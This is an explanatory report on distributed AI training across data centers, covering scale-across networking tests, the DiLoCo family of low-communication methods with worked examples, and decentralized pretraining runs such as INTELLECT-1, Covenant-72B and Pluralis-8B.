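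Because of these drawbacks, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses while they can get the power. It points out that Crusoe, a data center company, says it has designed a 1.8-gigawatt campus in Wyoming to grow to 10 gigawatts. If Crusoe can supply that much power, a developer could do the whole hypothetical run there.

### "Scale-across" networks and two vendor tests

Network companies now sell equipment for these links under the name "scale-across." Tom's Hardware, reporting from the Supercomputing 2026 conference (SC26) in November 2026, describes it as a third level of networking. "Scale-up" networks join the accelerators within one tightly integrated system, and "scale-out" networks join servers and racks into a cluster, usually inside one data center. Scale-across networks reach beyond that. Kannan Raj, an AI infrastructure architect at Oracle, told an industry conference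 in March 2026 that the term can mean anything from 10 kilometers to thousands, RCR Wireless reported.

NVIDIA announced its own scale-across product, Spectrum-XGS, in 2025. NVIDIA's *How to Connect Distributed Data Centers Into Large AI Factories* (2025) describes a test between sites 10 kilometers apart, in which Spectrum-XGS reached up to 1.9 times the bandwidth of off-the-shelf Ethernet. The test covered only the exchange that combines gradients, not a full training run.

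NVIDIA's test is better evidence because it involved actual training. NVIDIA trained a 340-billion-parameter model on 3,072 accelerators split between Chicago and Ashburn, at over 96 percent of the speed it got with the same number in Chicago alone. The split run used 49 percent of the accelerators' peak speed, compared with 51 percent for the Chicago run.

The measured round trip was 21 milliseconds, about twice the 10 milliseconds light needs to travel 1,000 kilometers of fiber and back. The route was probably much longer than the distance between the sites, or equipment along the way added delay. At the same ratio of delay to distance, the delay in Epoch AI's ring would rise from 24 milliseconds to about 50. One synchronization would then take roughly 240 milliseconds, just within the limit.

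NVIDIA reported this result itself, for software that helps sell its accelerators, and doesn't give the link's bandwidth or the test's length. The run was also much smaller than Epoch AI's, with 2 sites instead of 23 and about 1/1,200 as many accelerators. But it does show that synchronous training can still work with a delay of 21 milliseconds, and delay had been the main worry about distance.

The second example is a link between two data centers 83 kilometers apart, which the cloud company WhiteFiber offers to customers who want to use both as one cluster. In July 2026, WhiteFiber (2026) announced "initial R&D testing results" of 111.2 terabits per second (Tbps) and a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds. Light alone takes about 0.83 milliseconds to make the round trip through the fiber, so engineers can remove almost none of the remaining delay. On the same day, DriveNets (2026), which supplies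 the network, called the link a live commercial deployment "proven at production scale rather than in a lab." WhiteFiber's more modest wording probably describes the link's status at that point more accurately. The service launched commercially in October, with bandwidth increased to 136 Tbps, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster*.

At that speed, the gradient of DeepSeek-V3 would cross the link in about 80 milliseconds, compared with 18 minutes over the business internet line discussed earlier. The gradient of Epoch AI's 72-trillion-parameter model would take over 8 seconds, longer than a batch takes. The link would therefore be fast enough for many of today's models but far too slow for the 10-gigawatt run.

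There is less evidence on how well training runs over the WhiteFiber link. DriveNets reported in July that the validation compared racks within one site with a pair of racks split between the two sites. Haim, a marketing director at DriveNets, later wrote in *Inside WhiteFiber’s long-distance scale-across deployment* that training throughput "stayed close to same-site levels" for several kinds of work, including the most communication-heavy way of splitting a model. The companies haven't named a model trained across both sites. StorageReview's *WhiteFiber’s Project Redwood Links Two H200 Clusters Into One 111.2 Tbps Supercluster* points out that NVIDIA's 1,000-kilometer run mainly tested software, while WhiteFiber measured a network over a much shorter distance. Neither vendor has shown a link with both the length and the bandwidth that Epoch AI's run would need.

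### Difficulties that remain

Ohio State University researchers speaking at SC26 named propagation delay, congestion, packet loss and synchronization overhead as the main obstacles. Tom's Hardware concludes from their account that fast links don't necessarily make two large clusters behave like one. The researchers also noted that accelerator speeds are increasing faster than network speeds. As the computation in each step gets shorter, less of the data exchange can overlap with it.

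Congestion arises because training traffic comes in bursts. All the accelerators finish a step at about the same time and then send very large amounts of data over links that usually have less bandwidth than the network inside either site. When a switch begins to fill up, it can signal the senders to slow down, but data keeps arriving while the signal travels to them and for some time after, because more is already on its way. At 136 Tbps, about 15 gigabytes can arrive during a round trip of 0.9 milliseconds, and about 360 gigabytes would arrive during NVIDIA's 21-millisecond round trip. The switch has to store this data or lose some of it, so DriveNets puts switches with unusually large memories at the ends of the link.

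Lost data has to be sent again, and in synchronous training every site waits for it. Epoch AI accounts only for losses from random errors in the fiber, which it expects to cause about one retry per synchronization and a delay of about a millisecond. Congestion could cause far greater losses, but dedicated links reduce this risk because they carry no other customers' traffic. *GeoPipe* uses this approach in a testbed of 64 Huawei Ascend processors at three data centers, with an optical network designed to lose no packets and cross-site links running at 3.2 Tbps over 120 kilometers.

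At this scale, even short delays waste a lot of accelerator time. In Voice&Data's *Oracle Acceleron puts AI networking bottlenecks in focus*, Oracle executive Pradeep Vincent gives the example of a one-second delay on 100,000 accelerators, which wastes about 28 hours of accelerator time. On Epoch AI's 3.7 million accelerators, the same delay would waste over 1,000 hours. A broken link can waste much more, because the run may have to return to its last saved state. Raj said that with millions of links and components, some failures are certain. Google's method of temporarily dropping a faulty group of chips would help if the remaining sites can still reach one another.

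### How large the sites and links must be

Splitting the 10-gigawatt run would still leave every site very large. The smallest in Epoch AI's plan would have 300 megawatts of power and about 110,000 accelerators. On the same assumptions about speed, that site could perform 1.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. A data center of this size is hard to hide from satellites or from the utility that supplies it.

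The developer couldn't simply divide the same run among many small sites, because each link in the ring has to carry the full gradient, however small the sites it connects. A site needs 12 Pbps for its two links. Each rack has network ports for 28.8 Tbps, so supplying that traffic from the servers' own ports takes about 420 racks, which draw about 80 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that other network hardware could take over some of the work and halve this requirement. A run over 1,000 or more sites would need different methods, and Epoch AI sees little advantage in very small data centers "except perhaps for concealing them."

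Smaller runs can use smaller sites, however. A run of Grok 4's estimated size would need about 540 of the same racks for 100 days, drawing about 105 megawatts in total, or about 21 megawatts at each of five sites. A smaller model would also need much less bandwidth between sites.

The links for the largest runs are themselves construction projects. Zayo, a fiber company, announced in August 2026 that it would build more than 8,000 miles (about 13,000 kilometers) of new fiber, including six new long-distance routes, with NVIDIA as a customer. Casper (2026) reports in *Zayo, Nvidia Team Up to Expand Fiber for AI Traffic* that Zayo will own and operate the network and sell the remaining capacity to others. Work on this scale requires permits, construction crews and usually a public announcement.

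Some links can use fiber that is already in the ground. American companies have laid far more fiber than they use, and Kryś and colleagues suggest that large cloud companies could use this "dark fiber" to train over much greater distances. WhiteFiber's link runs over 12 strands of Zayo's dark fiber between two buildings owned by another company, QTS. At the same bandwidth per strand, a 6 Pbps link would need more than 500 strands, which may not be available on every long route. For a smaller training run across existing data centers, a developer might only need to lease fiber and install new equipment at each end.

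## How can sites train together over slow connections?

Data centers without dedicated fiber between them can communicate over ordinary internet connections at perhaps a few gigabits per second (Gbps), which is far too slow to exchange a large model's gradients after every batch. Low-communication training avoids this problem by having each site train alone for many steps, so the sites exchange results every few minutes instead of every few seconds.

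The best-known method is DiLoCo ("distributed low-communication"), from Google DeepMind. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) adapted it from federated learning, a way of training one model on many people's devices without collecting their data. Other researchers had already trained copies of a model separately and merged them periodically, but most synchronized at least every 20 steps, while DiLoCo usually waited 500.

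### One round of DiLoCo

Every site holds a complete copy of the model, and all the copies start the round with the same shared parameters, Θ. Site m then trains its copy on its own portion of the text for H steps. For these inner steps it uses AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models (an optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes to the parameters). The site ends up with parameters θₘ, which differ from those at every other site. It computes how far it has moved:

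Δₘ = Θ − θₘ

The M sites average these differences, and this is the only time in the round when they communicate:

Δ = (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_M) / M

Douillard and his co-authors call Δ the outer gradient, because a second optimizer treats it as if it were a gradient. This outer optimizer uses Nesterov momentum, which in its usual form is

v ← μ·v + Δ

Θ ← Θ − η·(Δ + μ·v)

where v is a fading total of the outer gradients so far (zero at the start), μ is the fraction of that total carried over to the next round, and η sets the length of the move. The best settings in the 2023 experiments were μ = 0.9 and η = 0.7. Every site then copies the new Θ, and the next round begins.

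Suppose a parameter starts the first round at 2.00 and two sites move it to 1.90 and 1.96. The differences, 0.10 and 0.04, average 0.07. With η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, the outer optimizer sets the parameter to 2.00 − 0.7 × (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.07) ≈ 1.907, slightly past the plain average of 1.93. Momentum moves parameters further when successive rounds move them the same way. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the rule is plain averaging, which did much worse in the tests.

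Averaging gradients after every batch gives the same result as training in one place, but DiLoCo doesn't, because from the second inner step onward each site computes its gradient from slightly different parameters. Researchers therefore have to find out by experiment whether the resulting model is as good.

The main experiment in 2023 trained a model of 150 million parameters across eight sites. After 24,000 ordinary steps, the sites trained for another 64,000 steps and synchronized every 500 steps (H = 500), or 128 times in total. Douillard and colleagues compared the results by perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token (lower is better). DiLoCo reached 15.02, while ordinary data parallelism reached 15.30 with the same amount of text and computing and 500 times as much communication.

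In the same experiment, the researchers spent the same amount of computing on eight times as many updates in sequence. This took eight times as long but lowered perplexity to 14.72, compared with 15.02 for DiLoCo with eight sites. DiLoCo saves time and bandwidth but improves the model less per operation than a long run at one site. Increasing the number of sites from eight to 64 used eight times as much computing but lowered perplexity only to 14.96.

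The method tolerated poor connections well. Synchronizing every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by 2.9 percent. When the researchers made each site miss half of its exchanges at random, perplexity rose by at most 2.1 percent. But the largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, about a thousandth of the size of the leading models of the time.

### How much bandwidth this saves

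A hypothetical model has 100 billion parameters and takes 10 seconds per training step. At 16 bits per parameter, one complete set of gradients or differences is 1.6 terabits.

| When the sites exchange | Bits per parameter | Data sent one way | Time available | Average bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every step | 16 | 1.6 terabits | 10 seconds | 160 Gbps |
| Every 100 steps | 16 | 1.6 terabits | 1,000 seconds | 1.6 Gbps |
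| Every 100 steps | 4 | 0.4 terabits | 1,000 seconds | 0.4 Gbps |

These figures are for data sent one way between two sites. When M sites average their results by passing them around a ring, each site sends 2(M − 1)/M times as much. For eight sites that is 1.75 times as much, which raises the last row to 0.7 Gbps.

The averages also leave out the pauses in the original DiLoCo, in which the sites stop training while they exchange results. Over a 1.6 Gbps link, the exchange takes 1,000 seconds, as long as the training between exchanges, so the accelerators sit idle half the time. To shorten the pause to 50 seconds, the sites need a 32 Gbps link, which goes unused while they train.

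*Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) simulated how much bandwidth sites need between them to keep their accelerators computing 95 percent of the time. For a model like DeepSeek-V3, ordinary data parallelism needed 687 Gbps, while DiLoCo with 100 steps between exchanges needed 72 Gbps. Communicating a hundredth as often reduced the required bandwidth only to about a tenth.

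### Streaming DiLoCo

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard, Donchev and colleagues, 2025) introduces three changes to deal with these bursts. The first is to divide the model into fragments of a few layers each and synchronize them at different times. With H = 100 and two fragments, for example, the sites synchronize one at steps 100, 200 and so on, and the other at steps 150, 250 and so on. Each site still trains each fragment separately for 100 steps between synchronizations, but never has to send the whole model at once.

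They also let the sites continue training while a fragment is in transit. A site sends its differences, takes τ more steps, and only then needs the combined result. By that time its own copy of the fragment has changed again, so it mixes the two:

θ ← α·θ + (1 − α)·Θ

Here θ is the site's current version of the fragment, Θ is the shared version that has just arrived, and α is the weight on the site's version. In tests with a 500-million-parameter model, a delay of up to 10 steps raised the loss (the prediction error that training is meant to reduce) by less than 0.2 percent. The researchers recommend a delay of no more than five steps.

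If the 100-billion-parameter model in the example has 108 layers and each fragment contains three of them, there are 36 fragments of about 44 gigabits each. A 1.6 Gbps link sends one fragment in 28 seconds, which is less time than three training steps take, so the accelerators never have to wait. The link is busy nearly all the time.

The third change was to send each difference as a 4-bit number, with one bit for the sign and three for the rough size. The receiving site converts these numbers to 32 bits before adding them, so that rounding errors don't accumulate in the sum.

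Douillard and colleagues tested all three changes together on a one-billion-parameter model, training it on up to 250 billion tokens. In the longest run, Streaming DiLoCo exchanged 11 terabytes of data, compared with 4,418 for ordinary data parallelism. Exchanging data less often reduced the total by a factor of 100, and using fewer bits per number reduced it by another factor of 4. Both models ended with a loss of 2.45. The researchers estimate that over a 1 Gbps link the run would take 8.75 hours with Streaming DiLoCo and 1,097 hours with ordinary data parallelism. With unlimited bandwidth, it would take 6.75 hours.

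These results are impressive, but the test had only two sites, which is the easiest case. The method also needs more memory, because each site must store the last shared parameters and the outer optimizer's momentum as well as its own copy of the parameters. This adds about two-thirds more data than in ordinary training. Most of the extra data can stay in a server's ordinary memory until its fragment is due, so the accelerators need only about 2 percent more memory for a 100-billion-parameter model.

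### Decoupled DiLoCo

In Streaming DiLoCo, all the sites still have to take the same number of steps, so a slow or broken site delays the others. In April 2026, a group at Google removed this requirement in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026). They divide the accelerators into "learners", each with a complete copy of the model, and connect them all to a central synchronizer. The learners train at their own speeds without waiting for one another.

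After each step, a learner sends the synchronizer a short message with the number of steps it has taken and tokens it has processed since its last update. When a fragment is due, the synchronizer waits until a minimum number of learners, the quorum K, have reported. It then collects their versions of the fragment, combines them, applies the outer optimizer and sends out the result. It leaves out of that round any learners that haven't reported in time. A learner that has been offline for a long time copies its state from a healthy learner before it rejoins.

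In most of its experiments the team set the quorum to one, so the synchronizer could in principle proceed with a single learner. To avoid doing so too often, it waits a little longer when there is time to spare:

spare time = τ × (length of a step) − (time to reach the quorum + time to synchronize)

With τ = 2 and steps of 10 seconds, 20 seconds are available. Reaching the quorum takes 3 seconds and synchronizing takes 8, which leaves 9 seconds. The synchronizer can use some of that time to include late learners.

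The team tested this grace period by training a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's chips and deliberately adding further differences in speed. When the synchronizer waited for all eight learners, the chips did useful work 84 percent of the time. A quorum of one raised this to 100 percent, but the average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period raised the score to 37.0 without making any chips wait.

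Learners that have done more work count for more in the average. The weight of learner m is

wₘ = tokens × (tokens ÷ steps)

and the outer gradient becomes

Δ = (w₁Δ₁ + … + w_M Δ_M) / (w₁ + … + w_M)

A learner that has processed 10 million tokens in 10 steps gets twice the weight of one that has processed 5 million in 5 steps. A third learner that took 20 steps to process 10 million tokens would get only the same weight as the second, because its batches were smaller and its gradients noisier.

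The team also changed the synchronizer so that, for most of the model, it averages the lengths and directions of the learners' differences separately. The team had found that differences from separate learners point in almost unrelated directions, so they partly cancel and the average of eight is only about a third as long as each one. With 16 learners, the change raised the average score from 52.7 to 54.5 on text tasks and from 28.2 to 33.6 on image tasks.

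Because the synchronizer only stores and combines parameters, it runs on ordinary processors and needs no accelerators. But somebody has to operate it, so the run would still have one coordinator even if the learners belonged to different companies.

### What Google has shown

Google's Decoupled DiLoCo method needs 0.84 Gbps between eight data centers, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary data parallelism, according to Google's announcement (Douillard, 2026). Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps and accelerators that compute 95 percent of the time. The 0.84 Gbps figure assumes 4-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the method needs 3.3 Gbps, a sixtieth of the bandwidth for ordinary data parallelism.

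The announcement also gives the share of time that chips spend on useful work when hardware often fails: 88 percent for Decoupled DiLoCo and 27 percent for ordinary training. These figures also come from a simulation, of 1.2 million chips, and the comparison is misleading. The 27 percent is for a system that can't drop broken hardware and has to stop until it is working again. Google already had a better system, which removed faulty groups of chips during the training of Gemini 2.5. The team's paper gives 58 percent for ordinary training with that ability.

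The simulation also assumes that each chip fails once a year, or one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. Meta's Llama 3 run had one unexpected interruption for roughly every six years of accelerator time. At Meta's rate, 1.2 million chips would fail about as often as 200,000 do in the simulation. In the nearest simulated case, with 150,000 chips, Decoupled DiLoCo reached 98 percent and the better form of ordinary training reached 88 percent. That gain is still worthwhile, but much smaller than the published chart suggests.

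The quality results come from real training. Google's Gemma 4 models averaged 64.1 percent accuracy with Decoupled DiLoCo and 64.4 percent with ordinary training. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team found that the two methods gave similar text scores for models of up to 9 billion parameters, but image scores with Decoupled DiLoCo were about 2 points lower at 5 billion and 1 point lower at 9 billion. Longer training seems to help, since a 2-billion-parameter model trained on 1.3 trillion tokens scored slightly higher with Decoupled DiLoCo on both text and image tasks. The team acknowledges that Acker and colleagues got worse models with another variant of DiLoCo than with data parallelism.

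Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbps. Douillard says existing internet links between data centers can provide about that much bandwidth. The run was roughly as fast as one with all the learners in a single data center, and more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links. The team calls the comparison with conventional training "somewhat contrived", because a company planning a conventional run would arrange for more bandwidth. The comparison with a single data center is better evidence that distance doesn't have to slow down a run of this size. Google operated all the sites, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work between companies.

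### The price in model quality

Charles and his co-authors carried out the most systematic study of how separate training affects a model's final loss. They used DiLoCo to train models of 35 million to 10 billion parameters, with up to eight copies synchronized every 30 steps, and compared the results with ordinary data parallelism. A plus sign in the table means that DiLoCo had a higher loss.

| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
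|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not reported |

Using more copies makes the result worse, but less so for larger models. A 1.1 percent difference in loss matters because loss falls very slowly as training grows. On the study's curve for ordinary training, lowering loss by 1.1 percent takes about 1.25 times as much computing.

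Epoch AI estimates from the study's tables that going from one copy to eight has the same effect as dividing the training compute by 1.5. One of the study's formulas gives a similar answer. Charles and colleagues fitted the loss L of DiLoCo to the number of parameters N and the number of copies M:

L ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

To cancel the effect of eight copies, N has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985) ≈ 1.28. The researchers used 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of N, or by a factor of about 1.6. This is more than the 1.25 above, partly because the formula's baseline is a single copy trained with DiLoCo's outer optimizer, which does slightly better than ordinary training.

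Epoch AI then extends its estimate to 10,000 copies. If every eightfold increase in copies multiplies the computing needed for the same model by 1.5, then 10,000 copies (8^4.43) would require 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6 times as much. The formula above gives nearly 9, so even a small change in the starting estimate makes a large difference when extrapolated this far.

Epoch AI calls the extrapolation naive, and neither number deserves much weight. The study tested at most eight copies, and the formula assumes the same percentage loss at every model size, although the table shows the gap shrinking as models grow. Still, the gap may not close completely. The study's separate curves for four copies and for ordinary training cross at about 4 billion parameters, which implies that four copies should do better above that size, but at 10 billion they were still 0.3 percent worse.

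The amount of extra computing depends on the number of copies of the model, and a copy can occupy one machine or a whole data center. A run across eight large sites has eight copies, even if each site has 100,000 accelerators. Such a run would probably need between a few percent and 50% more computing, which a developer with a strong reason to split the work could easily accept. A run across thousands of small contributors with a copy each would need far more extra computing, and each contributor would need enough memory for the whole model.

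### Compression and error feedback

The sites can reduce their traffic further by compressing what they send. Quantization stores each number in fewer bits. Sparsification sends only some of the numbers, usually the largest, and treats the others as zero. If the sites in the 100-billion-parameter example sent only the largest quarter of their 4-bit differences, their average traffic would drop from 0.4 to 0.1 Gbps, not counting the data needed to identify those numbers.

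Both kinds of compression throw information away. Error feedback is a way of getting most of it back later. Each site keeps a record e of what it has left out so far, and adds it to the next difference before compressing:

u = Δₘ + e

c = compress(u)

e ← u − c

The site sends only c. If the compression rounds to whole numbers and the true difference is 0.4 in every round, a site without error feedback sends 0 each time, and the parameter never changes. With error feedback, the site sends 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 over five rounds. The total is 2, the same as five times 0.4, so small changes are delayed but not lost. Error feedback needs additional memory, because e has one entry for every parameter.

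How far compression can go is uncertain. In the Decoupled DiLoCo experiments, reducing each value from 16 bits to 4 raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter model by 0.09 percent. The loss rose by 32 percent with 2 bits and by 83 percent with 1 bit, which made the models useless. In the 2025 tests of Streaming DiLoCo, setting some values to zero did significantly more harm than storing every value in 4 bits.

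Other researchers have nevertheless made sparsification work by combining it with error feedback. Epoch AI describes several such methods, including CocktailSGD, which its developers tested by fine-tuning models of up to 20 billion parameters. SparseLoCo combines DiLoCo with quantization and sparsification, and the organizers of the 72-billion-parameter Covenant run adopted it. Epoch AI expects developers can combine many of these techniques, but notes that most combinations are untested at scale and some will fail.

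### Dividing the model between sites

In DiLoCo and its successors, every site has to hold the whole model. For a model with 100 billion parameters, the parameters and AdamW's records alone take up more than a terabyte. A data center can easily hold that much, but a single gaming card can't, so contributors with small machines can only help train a large model if each of them holds a piece of it.

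Pipeline parallelism divides the model in this way, and Pluralis used it for its volunteer runs. However, the sites have to communicate for every batch, because each batch passes through all the stages and back again. If each token's activations are 10,000 16-bit numbers, a batch of a million tokens sends 160 gigabits across each boundary, and the gradients coming back are just as large. With 10-second steps, that is 16 Gbps in each direction.

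Slow connections become less of a problem as models grow. Ryabinin and colleagues, who developed a pipeline method called SWARM for slow and unreliable machines, call this the square-cube law. When the layers become twice as wide, the activations double in size but the arithmetic in each layer quadruples. Each stage therefore computes for longer per bit it sends, so the link can be slower relative to the accelerators.

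Pluralis goes further by changing the model itself. It restricts the activations sent between stages to a small set of directions, so far fewer numbers can describe them. Epoch AI reports that this reduces the data sent by up to 100 times, which would bring the 16 Gbps in the example down to 0.16 Gbps. The restriction is part of the model from the start of training, so the developer has to design the model around the slow links.

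Some researchers have also split the work by putting the alternative blocks of mixture-of-experts models on separate machines, and Pluralis has tried dividing up long texts. A developer could combine two methods. Each group of nearby sites could hold one copy of the model as a pipeline, and the groups could synchronize their copies with DiLoCo. This would limit both the number of copies and the memory each contributor needs.

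### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread

Reinforcement learning needs far less communication between most of its machines. Typically, many machines called generators, each with a copy of the model, produce several attempts at each task. A smaller group of accelerators, called the trainer, uses the attempts' scores to adjust the model's parameters, then sends the new parameters to the generators.

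The generators never exchange gradients and don't need to communicate with one another. They send the trainer mostly text, and an attempt of 10,000 tokens takes up only some tens of kilobytes. The large transfer is the model itself, which the trainer sends to the generators. A model with 32 billion parameters at 16 bits each is 512 gigabits, which takes eight and a half minutes to send over a 1 Gbps link.

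In asynchronous reinforcement learning, the generators keep working with their old model during this transfer. Epoch AI reports that they are often two to five updates behind the trainer. If the trainer updates the model every three minutes, a generator that takes eight and a half minutes to download it stays within that range. Attempts from a slightly outdated model are still useful for improving the current one. Pretraining has no equivalent to generating attempts, because every copy of the model has to contribute changes to the parameters.

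Generating text also takes up most of the machines' time. The trainer does more arithmetic per token, but generators produce tokens one after another and spend much of their time reading parameters from memory. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 trained a model with 32 billion parameters on attempts from scattered contributors. Its software discarded all the attempts at a task if they had the same score, since these give the trainer nothing to learn from. This further increased the share of work that went into generating, and the generators used four times as much computing as the trainer.

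The trainer is as hard to split across sites as it is in pretraining. If it is too large for one site, its accelerators have to exchange gradients over the long links or use a method such as DiLoCo. In INTELLECT-2, the trainer did a fifth of the computing and was best kept in one place, while the rest could run almost anywhere.

The quality of the resulting model is less clear. Kryś and colleagues cite benchmark results in which INTELLECT-2 seems to do worse than the model it started from. They don't know whether the cause was the distance between the machines or general weaknesses of this kind of training. Prime Intellect did the reinforcement learning for INTELLECT-3, the larger successor to INTELLECT-2, in a centralized setting.

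## How large a model have independent operators trained together?

The largest documented model that independent operators have pretrained together is Covenant-72B, which has 72 billion parameters. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that at least 70 participants contributed machines, which were linked by ordinary internet connections. The run took about 5 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the estimated training compute for Grok 4.

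The table lists the four main pretraining runs, with compute calculated at the usual six FLOP per parameter per token. "Open" means anyone with suitable hardware could join, and "approved" means the organizers chose the participants.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Participants | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | Approved; up to 14 nodes at once | Lidin and colleagues |
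| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Approved | Lidin and colleagues |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Open; up to 20 per round | Lidin and colleagues |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | Open; 330 nodes over 40 days | Avraham and colleagues |

### INTELLECT-1 and Consilience 40B

INTELLECT-1 used DiLoCo almost in its original form. At its peak the run had 14 nodes, each a server with eight H100s, for a total of 112 accelerators. The nodes trained separately for 100 steps, or about 38 minutes, and then exchanged their changes to the model's weights as 8-bit numbers. With 14 nodes the exchange took 8.3 minutes on average, so the accelerators were computing about 82 percent of the time.

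LLaMA-2-7B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster with about 40 percent more compute, is a fair comparison for quality. INTELLECT-1 scored lower on all seven tests that Lidin and colleagues gave both models. The gap was two points or less on four of them, but nine points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1 would score about 98 on its index of model capabilities, similar to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a small model from around the same time trained with a similar amount of compute. So INTELLECT-1 was roughly as good as expected for its compute, or a little worse.

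Consilience 40B did much worse for its size. Nous Research, a startup, trained it over its Psyche network with an optimizer called DeMo, which sends large changes first and saves small ones until they add up to large ones. Consilience used almost five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests. It got 24.2 percent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25. The two models learned from different text, so the scores don't prove that DeMo or the distance between machines was at fault. Lidin and colleagues also tested a model from the project's first run, and they describe the project as ongoing.

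### Covenant-72B

Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, required each participant to have at least eight NVIDIA B200 accelerators. Each participant held a complete copy of the model. Participants trained their copies separately for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes, and then combined their changes using SparseLoCo.

The compression was extreme. The software divides the model's parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Every change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so the saving is

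(4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

compared with sending every change as a 32-bit number. One participant's update shrinks from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Error feedback keeps the unsent changes for later rounds.

Lidin and colleagues report that the exchange took an average of 70 seconds per round over connections limited to 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads, so the accelerators were computing 94.5 percent of the time. These figures are inconsistent if the limit applies to a whole participant. In a full round, each participant downloads about 37 gigabytes of updates from 19 others, which would take ten minutes at 500 megabits per second and leave the accelerators computing less than 70 percent of the time. The figures roughly agree if the limit applies to each of a participant's eight accelerators, for a total of 4 gigabits per second. That is a good connection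 for a small data center, but few homes have it.

The model compares well with older models of its size. The next table gives the percentage of correct answers on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the right continuation of a passage), all measured by Lidin and colleagues.

| Model | Trained | FLOP | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 | 44.8 | 70.3 |
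| LLaMA-2-7B | In one cluster | 8.4 × 10²² | 41.7 | 45.1 | 76.2 |
| Consilience 40B | Over the internet | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 | 31.1 | 63.7 |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 | 56.8 | 80.6 |
| K2 | In one cluster | 5.5 × 10²³ | 65.5 | 53.8 | 82.9 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | In one cluster | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 | 57.4 | 84.3 |

Covenant-72B beat K2 on three of the seven tests and LLaMA-2-70B on two. It used a little over half as much computing as LLaMA-2-70B, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers have since learned to get more from the same amount of computing, largely through better data. The comparison therefore doesn't show that training over the internet doesn't reduce quality. Covenant AI also finished the run with about 14 billion tokens of selected text, including instructions, code and mathematics. This improved results on the harder tasks and slightly lowered scores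 on some of the easier ones, so it may account for part of the lead on MMLU. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons aren't fully controlled. The scores do rule out a loss of quality as large as Consilience's results might have suggested.

### Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B is a much smaller model, but its contributors had much weaker machines. It was trained later than the 8-billion-parameter Pluralis model that Epoch AI counted among the largest decentralized runs in 2025. Programs called "workers" run on graphics cards, and each holds one stage of the model. Other programs called "trainers", which need no graphics card, pick batches of text and send them through one worker per stage. Workers on the same stage occasionally average a small fraction of their parameters in the background to keep their copies similar.

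The run processed about 170,000 tokens per second. Avraham and colleagues put its efficiency at 4.2 tokens for every trillion operations that the pooled machines could perform, 63 percent of the efficiency of a conventional run on H100s. Dividing one number by the other gives the size of the pool:

170,000 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 40,000 trillion FLOP per second

This roughly equals the peak speed of 41 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. So the 330 contributor nodes, which weren't all present at once, supplied about as much computing power as five or six ordinary AI servers.

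The evidence on quality is in one respect better than for Covenant-72B, because Pluralis compared the run with a centralized reference run rather than with other companies' models. Avraham and colleagues report that the final loss was close to the reference run's. The model, with 8.6 billion parameters and 500 billion training tokens, is still far from the frontier.

### INTELLECT-2 and Core Automation

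INTELLECT-2 involved more machines than any of these runs, but it used them for reinforcement learning, not pretraining. Prime Intellect started from QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters, and used over 800 nodes to generate attempts for it to learn from. Epoch AI called it the largest decentralized reinforcement learning run as of December 2025. Because the model had already been pretrained, its size is little evidence of how large a model independent operators can train from scratch.

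Core Automation is a newer and less certain case. Jerry Tworek founded the lab after leaving OpenAI in January 2026, and The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* describes the lab's aim as automating AI research, starting with its own. In November 2026, the lab reportedly trained a model of about 32 billion parameters on two dissimilar clusters some 9,000 miles (14,500 kilometers) apart, joined by a 25 Gbps link. It is unclear who operated the clusters. If one company ran both, this was not multi-operator training.

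The reported figures give some idea of the method. At 16 bits per parameter, the model's gradient is 512 gigabits, which takes about 20 seconds to cross the link. The signal's travel time adds only about 0.07 seconds each way. Exchanging uncompressed gradients after every batch would waste a lot of time unless each batch took very long to process, so the laboratory probably exchanged results less often or compressed them. The size of the run also depends on the amount of training text. A 32-billion-parameter model would need about 2.5 trillion tokens to match Covenant-72B's training compute.

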